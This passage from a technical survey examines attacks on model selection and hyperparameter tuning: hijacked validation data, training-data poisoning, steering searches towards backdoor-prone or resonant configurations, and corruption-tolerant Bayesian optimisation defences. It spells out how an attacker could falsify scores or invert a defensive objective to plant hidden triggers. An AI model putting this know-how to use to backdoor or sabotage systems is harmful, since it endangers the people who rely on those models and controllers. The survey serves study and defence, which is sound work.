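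Generalisation error had by far the highest success rate, at 81 of 82 groups of networks. But this test is very hard to fail, because the clean set selects the network with the lowest loss on that same set, so choosing any other network counts as a success. Meaningless images might have done as well, and Petrucci and colleagues don't report trying any. Without this metric, the average success rate falls to about 67%. The latency attacks succeeded about 62% of the time on average, which may not be much better than picking networks at random.

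On speech, the latency attack succeeded in three of seven groups, whether the attacker had white-box or black-box knowledge. The attack on firing neurons succeeded in none of the seven with white-box knowledge and in two with black-box knowledge. Petrucci and colleagues suspect that their generator is poorly suited to sequences such as sound.

The next table shows how much the metrics changed when the attacker replaced the whole validation set and the victim chose from the full grid. Each number is the selected network's metric divided by the metric of the network the clean set would have selected, so 1 means no change. Where the white-box and black-box results differ, the white-box result comes first.

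| Hijack metric | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on clean data | 21.27 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 4.14 / 2.32 |
| Latency | 3.82 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Simulated energy | 1.24 | 1.01 | not measured |
| Firing neurons | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 / 0.81 |

The abstract's headline figure, an average "88.30% decrease in generalization capabilities", is based on loss, not accuracy. The six loss ratios average 8.55, and $1 - 1/8.55$ is 0.883. MNIST dominates that average. On CIFAR-10, the task closest to the running example, the loss rose by only 12% to 18%. The reported 83.33% increase in latency comes entirely from MNIST, since the attacked networks for the other two tasks were no slower. The 105.85% energy figure combines a 12.65% rise in simulated energy with a 167.98% rise in firing neurons. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues published a shorter version, *Model Selection Hijacking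 Adversarial Attack*, in April 2026 that keeps the ratios but drops these averages.

The large MNIST effects may have arisen because a validation set full of unrecognisable images could favour a network that failed to train. If so, the attack made the selection worse without controlling which network was chosen. Petrucci and colleagues seem to say that all four attacks selected the same MNIST network. A network that has learned nothing gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so its loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on any image, if the victim uses the standard cross-entropy loss. A good network is often confident even about a meaningless image, and if it gives the attached label a probability of 0.001, its loss is 6.9. The loss ratio of 21.27 fits this explanation, since 2.30 is 21.27 times 0.108, a plausible loss for a good network on MNIST.

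Replacing only part of the validation set also worked on the two image tasks. Petrucci and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of it and saw no clear advantage in replacing all of it. On speech the results were erratic, and the selected network sometimes had a much lower hijack metric than the one selected with the clean set.

A small share of generated images in the validation data can change which model is selected, because the victim selects on loss. Suppose a good network has a loss of 0.20 on real photographs and 8 on generated ones, while a poor network has losses of 0.50 and 2.3. If 10% of the validation samples are generated, the good network averages 0.98 and the poor one 0.68, so the victim selects the poor one.

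### From a grid to Bayesian optimisation

Every victim in the MOSHI experiments used grid search over networks small enough to train on one graphics card, and compared them on a single fixed validation set. Pajola and colleagues leave other validation methods, such as cross-validation, to future work. Neither version tests Bayesian optimisation.

The basic problem carries over, because Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of whatever function the scores describe, and tampering can move that maximum. Suppose the best configuration has a true accuracy of 0.940, but the highest score on the altered photographs goes to a configuration with a true accuracy of 0.925. A search that works well will settle on the second configuration, and more firmly the longer it runs. If the false function is smooth enough, GP-UCB's guarantee helps the attacker, as it did in the steering attacks. Unlike in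 those attacks, the attacker doesn't have to falsify a score each time the search tries a good configuration outside the target region.

It is less clear whether an attacker could make suitable samples. MOSHI's generator needs the full list of candidate configurations, but Bayesian optimisation chooses most of its candidates during the search. The black-box results show that samples can work on retrained networks from the same grid, but not that samples made for learning rates of 0.001 and 0.005 would have the intended effect at 0.003. An attacker could train networks across the whole range, but this would take roughly as much computation as running the search.

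A grid search is certain to evaluate the attacker's preferred configuration, while Bayesian optimisation may never reach it. If the altered data creates a narrow false peak, the first few runs could miss it, and nothing in the surrogate model would then direct the search there. A broad false peak would be easier to find, but the attacker would need samples that raise the scores of a range of configurations.

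### Poisoned training data and tuned weight decay

If an attacker alters only the training data, the scores remain correct and tuning can help the team. Carnerero-Cano and others showed this in a series of papers that began five years before MOSHI. They studied L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and is equivalent to weight decay in plain gradient descent.

Earlier work on poisoning had kept the strength of regularisation fixed, often at the value that worked best on clean data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that this overstates the threat, because a team that tunes its hyperparameters on the poisoned data would choose a different value. They write the contest as a two-level optimisation problem:

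$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p}\ L(D_{\text{val}}, w^{*}) \qquad \text{where} \qquad w^{*} \in \arg\min_{w} L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \lambda, w).$$

The inner level is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^{*}$ that best fit both the clean training data $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poisoned data $D_p$. At the outer level, the team chooses the regularisation strength $\lambda$ to minimise the validation loss, and the attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximise it. The attacker knows the validation data but can't change it.

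In this formula, the team chooses $\lambda$ first and the attacker responds. In practice, the poison is already in the data when the team starts tuning, which favours the team because it can respond to that poison. An exact solution would therefore give an upper limit on the validation loss when the poison comes first. But exact solutions are infeasible to compute, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues work backwards through the training steps to estimate how the validation loss depends on each poisoned example and on $\lambda$, then adjust both a little at a time. This may find only a local solution, so a stronger attack could exist.

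In a small example with 16 training points in each of two classes, one well-placed poisoned point clearly shifts the line that separates the classes when there is no regularisation. With strong regularisation, the line hardly moves. The regularisation strength $\lambda$ that minimises validation loss is largest when the poisoned point is where it could do the most harm.

The most extensive tests come from Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They trained logistic regression and small neural networks to tell apart two kinds of image, such as aeroplanes and frogs, using 5,000 training examples, and replaced up to 35% of these with poison. The results were similar for both kinds of model:

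| Regularisation | Error without poison | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed at a high value | Higher, because the model underfits | Rises less |
| Tuned on trusted validation data | Low | Rises moderately |

For logistic regression, the weight decay chosen by cross-validation on clean data gave little protection. The tuned value rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off, as expected if bad training data pushes a search towards stronger weight decay. Some of the remaining damage may come from the stronger weight decay itself, which also limits what the model can learn from clean examples.

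*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier preprint by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), reports results for a neural network that separates dogs from fish. With very weak regularisation, the test error reached 12% when 16.6% of the training data was poisoned. With tuned regularisation, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the training data was poisoned.

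This protection depends on a trusted validation set. Cross-validation on the poisoned data wouldn't provide one, because every split would contain poison and the scores would partly reward models for fitting it. The trusted set can be small, and in the 2023 tests it had 500 or 1,000 examples. A larger set sometimes made the result worse, because the attacker also knew the set and could use it to design better poison.

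MOSHI rewrites the data that this defence relies on. An attacker who controlled both datasets could poison the training data and then choose validation samples that favour weak regularisation. Neither group tested this combination. The defence also covers only attacks that raise the overall error, whereas a backdoor can leave the validation loss almost unchanged.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ with gradients rather than Bayesian optimisation, which they considered too slow when there are many hyperparameters because each configuration needs a full training run. With only one or two hyperparameters, any search that reliably finds the lowest validation loss should choose a similar $\lambda$ on the same poisoned data.

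In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a second goal of keeping the poisoned points hard to detect. Their attacks got past existing defences for models that predict numbers, and some of those defences made the results worse than using no defence. Their defence, BayesClean, uses a Bayesian model's uncertainty to decide which training points to reject. It did better than earlier defences when the poisoned points were numerous and hard to detect.

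The two-level problem has also become a test case for optimisation methods. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker changes the target values of real training points, within a budget, to raise the error on a validation set they know but can't alter. The resulting models also did badly on separate test data.

The closest recent parallel to MOSHI is *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which studies a team that scores training examples from outside suppliers and fine-tunes a language model on the highest-scoring ones. A malicious supplier writes examples that earn high scores but change the model's behaviour after training. Like MOSHI's attacker, the supplier can't change the selection code and can influence the scores only through the data.

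## Can a steered search produce a model with hidden behaviour?

An attacker who steers the classifier search towards almost no weight decay may not care about weight decay itself. They may want a network that misbehaves in a way the team never measures, such as answering "cat" whenever a small yellow square appears in one corner. A steered search can deliver such a network only if four premises hold:

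1. The search's objective does not measure the behaviour.
2. The strength of the behaviour depends on the configuration.
3. The attacker can tilt the search towards configurations where the behaviour is strong.
4. No later test finds it.

Experiments support each of the four premises in at least some settings, but no published work seems to demonstrate all four together in a Bayesian search.

### Equal scores, different networks

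Many different sets of weights usually fit the same training data about equally well, and validation scores can't distinguish them if they are computed on more data of the same kind. Alexander D'Amour and others, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. They found similar gaps in medical and language models.

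Hyperparameters can also change properties that accuracy doesn't measure. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied adversarial examples, which are photographs with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can craft the changes on a similar network and hope they also work on the target, or can probe the target directly. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to changes crafted on another network by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to direct probing by up to 28%. The team's validation score would not show either effect.

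Underspecification matters most when configurations nearly tie. Suppose two of them score 94.2% and 94.1% on 10,000 validation photographs, twice as many as the team in the running example has. The gap is ten photographs. The standard error of each score, which is the typical error from having drawn these photographs and not others, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94\times 0.06}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0024,$$

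or 0.24 percentage points. This slightly exaggerates the uncertainty in the comparison, because both networks label the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 300 photographs, with a split of 155 to 145. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 17, so a difference of ten is still weak evidence that the leading network is better.

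A very small falsification can therefore change which configuration wins. Someone with access to the log can subtract 0.0011 from the leading score. Someone with access to the validation data can take six photographs that only the leader gets right and replace their labels with the other network's answers. The leader then goes from ten more correct answers than the other network to two fewer.

Repeating the winning run once would not expose the manipulation. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.002, the team needs about 13 unmanipulated repeats before a shift of 0.0011 is twice the standard error of their average. The team also has little reason to investigate, because accepting the false winner loses almost no accuracy.

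### Training settings and the strength of a backdoor

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that backdoors depend on hyperparameters. It assumes that an attacker can poison part of the training data but cannot alter the training process. As the poisoned share rises, a network at first fails to learn the trigger and then learns it quickly. The paper defines the resistance point as the share at which this rapid learning begins to slow, and approximates it by the share at which the backdoor reaches about half its maximum effectiveness. A higher resistance point means the attacker has to poison more data.

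Nobody knows in advance which backdoor an attacker will choose, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure resistance with one that is deliberately easy to learn. Its trigger is an artificial pattern covering 5% of the input. They argue that a real attacker would use a smaller trigger, because patches of this size can fool even an unpoisoned network. Realistic backdoors should therefore need more poisoned data than this one.

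Their search has four steps:

1. Train 99 networks to find a configuration with high accuracy.
2. Train 27 more with that configuration and increasing amounts of poison to find its resistance point.
3. Poison the data at twice that level and train 360 networks, looking for configurations that keep their accuracy but fail to learn the backdoor.
4. Measure the resistance point of the configuration chosen from these.

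The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of poisoned training examples.

| Task | Needed with the accurate configuration | Needed with the resistant one | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3 | 16 | 2.8 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 21 | 72 | 2.2 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 50 | 197 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 51 | 128 | 3.3 |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 10 | 39 | 1.3 |

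The resistant settings also helped against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. For a single-pixel trigger, the number of poisoned photographs needed rose from about 97 to 294. But raising the resistance point for the easy backdoor about ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.4 points. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only ten epochs and reached 89.3% accuracy, so the trade-off might differ for a fully trained classifier.

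Accuracy and resistance to backdoors depended on different settings. On CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) accounted for 36% of the variation in accuracy but only 5% of the variation in how well networks learned the easy backdoor. This makes it possible to change one while barely affecting the other.

The dependence helps attackers as well as defenders. When a tuning tool accepts only one objective, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the two measurements as

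$$\alpha A_{\text{main}} - (1-\alpha)A_{\text{backdoor}},$$

where $A_{\text{main}}$ is ordinary accuracy, $A_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, and $\alpha$ sets their relative importance. An attacker who changes the minus sign to a plus gets a search for accurate networks that learn backdoors easily. They could run it on their own computers and use the result to choose a target region. If the team uses the defensive version, the attacker has a second set of scores to falsify.

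Lachnit and Karame found the same dependence in federated training (*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, 2025). In their main tests, 10 of the 100 participants were malicious and attacked for 200 rounds, after the model had trained for 1,000. The server sets the honest participants' hyperparameters, while the malicious ones choose their own. The table shows the drop in the attacker's maximum backdoor accuracy, in percentage points, when the honest settings changed. The last four columns are for published attacks.

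| Change in the honest settings | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4 | 52 | 41 | 32 |
| Local epochs per round from 2 to 20 | 13 | 62 | 35 | 27 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 4 | 24 | 67 | Training sometimes collapsed |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 10 |

Weight decay had a larger effect after the attack ended. Honest training gradually erases a backdoor, and the stronger weight decay shortened the time the backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy by 62% to 100%, depending on the attack. It usually reduced ordinary accuracy by no more than 2.4 points. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor therefore has a reason to steer a federated search towards almost no weight decay.

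Attackers can adjust their own settings in response. When the honest participants used a learning rate of 0.1, an FCBA attacker gained about 11 points by using 0.2 rather than 0.1. But choosing the honest participants' settings well still limited what attackers could gain from any adjustment. With those settings tuned and no other defence, backdoor accuracy under A3FL fell by up to 20.9 points and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 98.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

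Part of the attack's apparent strength in the original A3FL experiments came from an innocent choice of training schedule. The honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held it at 0.02 instead, the backdoor's accuracy after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%, while ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

### What steering would add to a poisoning attack

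Attackers can steer GP-UCB on test functions, and altered validation data can change which network a grid search selects. To plant a backdoor with either method, the attacker must also know which hyperparameter settings make the backdoor strong, and must keep accuracy at those settings competitive.

An ordinary search may already choose settings that make a model easy to poison. In the *Mithridates* experiments, tuning for accuracy alone produced settings under which a model learned a hidden behaviour from only three poisoned photographs on CIFAR-10 and 51 on ImageNet. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had to search specifically for resistance to find more resistant settings. False scores would therefore probably help the attacker most when the team is looking for resistant settings, or when the most accurate settings happen to be resistant.

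Judging by the same experiments, steering would then reduce the poison needed by a factor of about 2.5 to 5. Many attackers could get the same effect by poisoning more data. Someone who can add 97 altered photographs to a public collection can often add 294, which is probably easier than breaking into a tuning log. Steering the search becomes more useful if the collection limits how much each contributor can add.

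A steered search could also decide whether a fixed amount of poison works at all. With the data poisoned at twice the original resistance point (about six photographs on CIFAR-10), the resistant settings reduced the easy backdoor's accuracy to almost zero on every task except ImageNet, where it fell from 70% to 25%. An attacker who had already planted those six photographs would therefore gain a great deal by making the resistant settings look bad.

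Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this. Such an experiment would falsify the scores in a Bayesian search, train a network on poisoned data using the configuration the search chose, and compare the network's backdoor with that of a network configured by an honest search. The poisoning attacks of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues influence the choice of hyperparameters, but they are designed to increase errors overall, not to plant a hidden trigger. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) combines Bayesian optimisation with a backdoor, but the attacker runs the search to find a small trigger that a classifier of three-dimensional shapes learns easily, and nobody falsifies the search's scores.

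### A hidden resonance in a cruise controller

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gives a closer example of hidden behaviour introduced through tuning. It describes attacks on the controllers that keep a car at a safe distance or in its lane. Such a controller turns measurements into acceleration or steering, using a few numbers that engineers derive from recorded drives. One of the two types attacked, the PID controller, has three such numbers, which set how strongly it responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing.

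The attacker changes part of the recorded driving data to maximise the controller's worst-case gain, which is the largest factor by which it amplifies an oscillation of any frequency. They limit the size of each change and reject any that would make the controller unstable, since engineers would notice an unstable car. The resulting controller drives normally but overreacts to oscillations at one frequency.

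The attacker drives two cars ahead of the victim and triggers a crash by speeding up and slowing down at that frequency. The car in between has an honest controller, which follows the attacker's movements and passes the oscillation back. The victim's controller amplifies it, braking and accelerating at the wrong moments, until the victim hits the middle car in a collision that doesn't involve the attacker.

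Burbano and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator at speeds from 72 to 104 km/h, with gaps of 15 and 20 metres. The table shows the share of attacks that ended in a crash.

| Attacker's maximum acceleration | PID, poisoned | LQR, poisoned | Either type, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |

LQR, the other type of controller, minimises a combined measure of error and effort. The widely quoted 100% crash rate applies only to the harder manoeuvres. In lane-keeping tests, patches on the road produced the oscillation and pushed a car with a poisoned PID controller 62% of its width over the lane boundary, while a car with a clean controller only touched the line. The distance-keeping attack also worked on small robots in a laboratory, in half the attempts with the gentlest manoeuvre and in all attempts with stronger ones.

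One proposed defence penalises large values during tuning, much as weight decay does. It reduced the worst-case gain in three of four cases, but had no effect on the LQR controller for distance-keeping. The gain there stayed at 14.31 decibels, an amplification of about five times. In LQR tuning, the penalty applies to intermediate quantities and not to the controller itself. The other defence, designed for LQR, requires the gain to stay below a chosen limit for every change to the data up to a given size. There are infinitely many such changes, but a theorem from control theory reduces them to a single condition that a computer can check. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker makes larger changes than the engineers allowed for.

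In *BADControl*, the engineers' software calculates both types of controller directly from the driving data, without Bayesian optimisation or falsified scores. But engineers also use Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers, and usually score each setting by how well the system performs in normal operation. That score may not reveal a resonance that normal driving never excites. Steering a search over three numbers towards a resonant controller looks more feasible than steering a search over fourteen hyperparameters towards a network with a particular trigger, though both are untested.

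### Attacks on architecture search

Architecture search chooses a network's structure, such as which operations it uses and how they connect. It works much like hyperparameter tuning, but a structure can encode more of a behaviour than a learning rate can.

Tampering can make these searches return worse networks. Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021), in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, added useless operations to the list from which the ENAS search algorithm builds networks. With 300 copies of a layer that discards 90% of its input, the test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 25% to 82%. The attack required no access to the data, but a team would easily notice both the altered list and the high error. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, instead poisoned the training data while keeping every label correct. The search was surprisingly robust,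 and randomly changing labels did more harm than their carefully designed samples.

Neither attack produced hidden behaviour. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. Its attacker searches 15,625 network structures for one that is unusually easy to fool, then publishes it for others to use. To avoid training every candidate, the attacker estimates how easily a second network, the trigger generator, could learn to fool each one. In a sample of 900 structures, this estimate closely tracked the success of attacks but had little connection with accuracy.

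After training on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the chosen structure had an accuracy of 94.3%, and the attacker could make it give the desired answer 81.5% of the time. A standard ResNet-18 reached 96.1% accuracy, and the same kind of attack worked 59.7% of the time. On two randomly chosen structures, the attack worked 53% and 47% of the time. All four networks therefore had the weakness, and it was strongest in the one the search selected. The attacker trains a new trigger generator for each network, and the generator produces a different trigger for each photograph, so most of the details of the attack are in the generator rather than the published structure.

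Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, tried to make a search build a backdoor with one fixed trigger by rewarding structures whose performance dropped when the trigger appeared. The search found structures with a measurable drop, but it was too small to meaningfully change the network's answers, and nearly all the effects disappeared within a few epochs of further training. The researchers attribute this to the limited set of structures the search could build. When they designed a checkerboard detector by hand and wired it into the network, the backdoor survived complete retraining on new data, and accuracy fell to random guessing whenever the checkerboard appeared.

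*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), lists "malicious reward shaping" as a type of attack, in which someone alters the score that a victim's search maximises so that it favours structures with backdoors. The survey cites Pang and colleagues, whose attacker ran the entire search and did not tamper with anyone else's. Poisoning a victim's search is plausible, since whoever can change the score could use the same estimate of vulnerability. But the cited experiments don't show that it would work when the search must also produce a model with the high accuracy the victim wants.

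### How much a choice of configuration can convey

A search can create only a limited amount of behaviour by choosing configurations. Picking one of 1,000 conveys at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and almost everything in them comes from the data, the training code and the network's architecture.

If honest training on clean data produces a certain behaviour by accident with probability $p$ in each network, the chance that at least one of 1,000 trained networks has it is at most $1000p$. If the behaviour appears in one network in 500, an attacker who can inspect all 1,000 will probably find one that has it. If it appears in one in a billion, as might be true of always answering "cat" when shown an exact yellow square, the attacker's chance is at most one in a million.

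Continuous hyperparameters don't remove this limit in practice. A computer can represent far more than 1,000 learning rates, and tiny differences between them may lead to different networks, much as different random seeds do. But the attacker usually can't predict which difference produces which behaviour, so they have to train the networks to find out, and each doubling of the number of networks adds only one bit.

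Poisoned data can convey much more. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits, so the three photographs that were enough for the easy backdoor could carry up to about 74,000. Choosing the order of 45,000 training photographs could convey about 630,000 bits. Bober-Irizar and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted backdoors by reordering unaltered training data. A search that can only pick a random seed doesn't give an attacker this power, because it chooses among a small number of orders that the attacker didn't design.

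However, a few bits are enough for a simple behaviour. The three numbers of a PID controller can create a resonance because the attacker only has to strengthen the response at one frequency, and the physics of the car produces the rest of the behaviour. A search could similarly select a network that is less robust to adversarial examples, or one that performs badly on a small group of inputs.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed an effect of this second kind when they removed 90% of the cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data. Configurations that resisted backdoors also had lower accuracy on cats, probably because these settings discouraged the network from learning rare cases, which included both cats and poisoned examples. If cats also made up about 1.1% of the validation data, a 20-point fall in accuracy on cats would lower the overall score by only 0.22 points. An attacker who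 wanted a classifier that failed on cats could search for such configurations without poisoning any data.

A search can therefore select or strengthen a behaviour that comes from the data, the code or the model's structure, but it is very unlikely to create a detailed one on its own.

### Whether later tests would find the behaviour

Testing the finished classifier on another 10,000 ordinary photographs would not reveal how it responds to the yellow square, because none of them contains one. The team would have to look specifically for hidden behaviour.

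Some methods look for a trigger by searching for the smallest change that makes a network give the same answer to many different photographs. A suspiciously small change suggests a backdoor. Childress and colleagues report that these methods work well for a simple trigger, such as a fixed patch, but less well when a trigger has several parts. They also describe DeBackdoor, a newer tool that needs only the network's answers and a set of clean examples less than 1% of the size of the training data. In its developers' experiments, it detected backdoors almost perfectly across several attacks and types of network. Steering the hyperparameter search does not help hide a yellow square from such tools. It might make detection easier, since a strongly learned trigger gives a clearer signal.

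Inspecting the training code is less useful here. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch added to a network's structure. A steered search adds no such branch, so the team sees a standard network with a believable learning rate and weight decay.

A capable test can miss a behaviour because it searches in the wrong way, as happened with the controllers. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a tool that looks for dangerous driving manoeuvres, for more than 15 hours on each poisoned controller. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR. Acero always chose the action that would bring the cars closest to a collision at that moment, but the attack has to let the danger recede before it can build up the oscillation. Directly calculating how strongly the controller amplifies each frequency would measure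 the quantity that the attacker increased, although an engineer would still have to recognise the peak as abnormal.

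## What can be guaranteed when the total falsification is limited?

A Bayesian search can withstand false scores if the attacker's total change to them stays below a limit, $C$. Theorists have designed algorithms for this case and proved upper bounds on their regret. These proofs are useful for searches of thousands of runs, but much less so for a tuning job of fifty.

### Widening the confidence bounds

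GP-UCB goes wrong after a false score because its uncertainty bonus allows only for random noise. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proposed the simplest remedy, a larger bonus. Their search tries

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\ \tilde\mu_{t-1}(x) + \left(\beta_t + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ is the prediction from all recorded scores, including the false ones. The multiplier $\beta_t$ would be enough without an attacker, and $\lambda$ is the surrogate's assumed noise variance.

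The extra $C/\sqrt{\lambda}$ is large enough because a prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded scores. If score $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the prediction for $x$, the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is at least $\lambda w_i^2$, so no weight exceeds $\sigma(x)/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Changes that add up to $C$ therefore move the prediction by at most $C\sigma(x)/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

In the earlier example, one unit is 0.02 of accuracy and the attacker replaces a score of +1 with −2. With $\lambda = 1$ and a bonus of two standard deviations, the neighbouring configuration has an upper bound of 0.85. If the algorithm allows for a total falsification of $C = 3$, the bonus increases to five standard deviations and the upper bound to 3.32, so the search is much less likely to abandon the neighbour permanently.

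Bogunovic and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ in their proofs rather than the true noise variance. If $\lambda$ were set to the example's true noise variance of 0.01, allowing for $C = 3$ would add 30 standard deviations to the bonus.

The regret proof for GP-UCB still works with the larger multiplier. Leaving out constant factors, it gives

$$R_T \lesssim C\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + \left(B+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + \gamma_T\sqrt{T},$$

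where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain, $B$ limits the roughness of the objective and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Only the first term comes from the attack. Average regret per run still shrinks towards zero if $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T/\gamma_T}$ and the other terms grow more slowly than $T$.

### Fast and slow learners

The wider bonus makes the search explore more even when nobody attacks. To avoid most of this extra exploration, Bogunovic and colleagues combine two learners in the Fast-Slow GP-UCB algorithm. At each step, it picks the slow learner with probability $1/C$ and the fast learner otherwise, and each learner uses only the data from its own runs.

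The attacker has a total budget of $C$ and must commit to a false score for each configuration before the algorithm picks a learner. The algorithm picks the slow learner with probability $1/C$, so that learner receives at most $C \times 1/C = 1$ unit of corruption on average and needs only slightly wider bounds, whatever the value of $C$. The fast learner gets most of the runs and uses ordinary bounds, which an attacker can make wrong. The slow learner's bounds also apply to it, so it never tries a configuration that the slow learner has ruled out.

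The algorithm also compares the two learners' bounds. If the fast learner's upper bound for some configuration falls below the slow learner's lower bound, at least one of the bounds is wrong, and the algorithm switches permanently to the widened version of GP-UCB. Without an attack, the algorithm's regret is within a constant factor of ordinary GP-UCB's.

This version still needs a value for $C$. When the budget is unknown, Bogunovic and colleagues use about $\log_2 T$ learners and pick learner $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Any learner with $2^{\ell} \ge C$ is picked rarely enough to be safe, and if it rules out a configuration, the learners picked more often can't try that configuration either. The regret bound is again roughly $C$ times the bound without an attack, with an extra logarithmic factor.

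In a search of 128 runs with $C = 10$, the fourth learner is the first safe one, and it gets about eight runs. Those runs have to correct the faster learners' errors. The method also fails against an attacker who edits the log after each run, because they can see which learner produced the score and save the falsification budget for the slow one.

### Repeating runs and discarding configurations

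The 2020 bound multiplies the attacker's budget $C$ by $\sqrt{T}$, so the same amount of falsification can do more damage in a longer search. The 2022 algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues, Robust GP Phased Elimination, largely removes this effect for smooth objectives by repeating runs. Its guarantee holds against a stronger attacker, who sees each configuration before choosing the corruption, but the algorithm needs $C$ as an input.

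The algorithm works in epochs, with planned lengths of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each epoch has five steps:

1. **Plan the runs.** The algorithm lists the configurations to try, always picking the one with the highest uncertainty among those still in contention. Uncertainty doesn't depend on scores, so it can write the whole list before training anything.
2. **Switch rarely.** While planning, it updates the uncertainties only when the determinant of $\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{K}/\lambda$, which measures the information collected, has grown by more than a fixed factor $\eta$, such as 2. Until then it keeps listing the same configuration.
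3. **Repeat each configuration.** Every configuration on the list gets at least a share $\psi$ of the planned epoch length. If the planned length is 32 and $\psi$ is 0.1, a configuration that appears only once on the list still gets four runs.
4. **Average the repeats.** The surrogate uses the average score of each configuration, and only runs from the current epoch.
5. **Discard the losers.** The algorithm permanently drops every configuration whose widened upper bound is below the highest widened lower bound.

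If an attacker takes one unit off a single score, the average of ten repeats falls by only 0.1. Lowering the average by a full unit takes ten units of falsification in total. This protection comes from running the repeats, not from changing how predictions are made. An ordinary Gaussian process already gives equal weight to repeated runs of one configuration, so replacing their scores with the average leaves its predictions unchanged.

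Rare switching keeps the number of different configurations small enough to repeat each one. Each switch multiplies the determinant by more than $\eta$, and the determinant's logarithm can't exceed $2\gamma_T$, so there are at most $2\gamma_T/\ln\eta$ switches. Bogunovic and colleagues therefore set $\psi = \ln\eta/(2\gamma_T)$, which guarantees every configuration a share without making the epoch much more than twice its planned length.

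If $l_h$ is the planned length of epoch $h$ and $u_h$ the actual length, the algorithm widens its bounds by

$$\frac{C\sqrt{u_h}}{l_h\,\psi\,\lambda}$$

standard deviations. This shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{l_h}$. Early epochs have wide bounds and discard little, so false scores at the start do less lasting harm than they do to GP-UCB. Late epochs have many repeats, and the same budget hardly moves their averages.

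The regret bound is

$$R_T \lesssim \beta\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + C\gamma_T^{3/2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ is the ordinary confidence multiplier. The length of the search cancels out of the corruption term except through $\gamma_T$. In an epoch of $l$ runs, the widening is about $C\gamma_T/\sqrt{l}$ standard deviations and the remaining uncertainty is about $\sqrt{\gamma_T/l}$. Multiplying the two gives a regret per run of about $C\gamma_T^{3/2}/l$, and over $l$ runs this adds up to $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$.

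### Smooth and rough objectives

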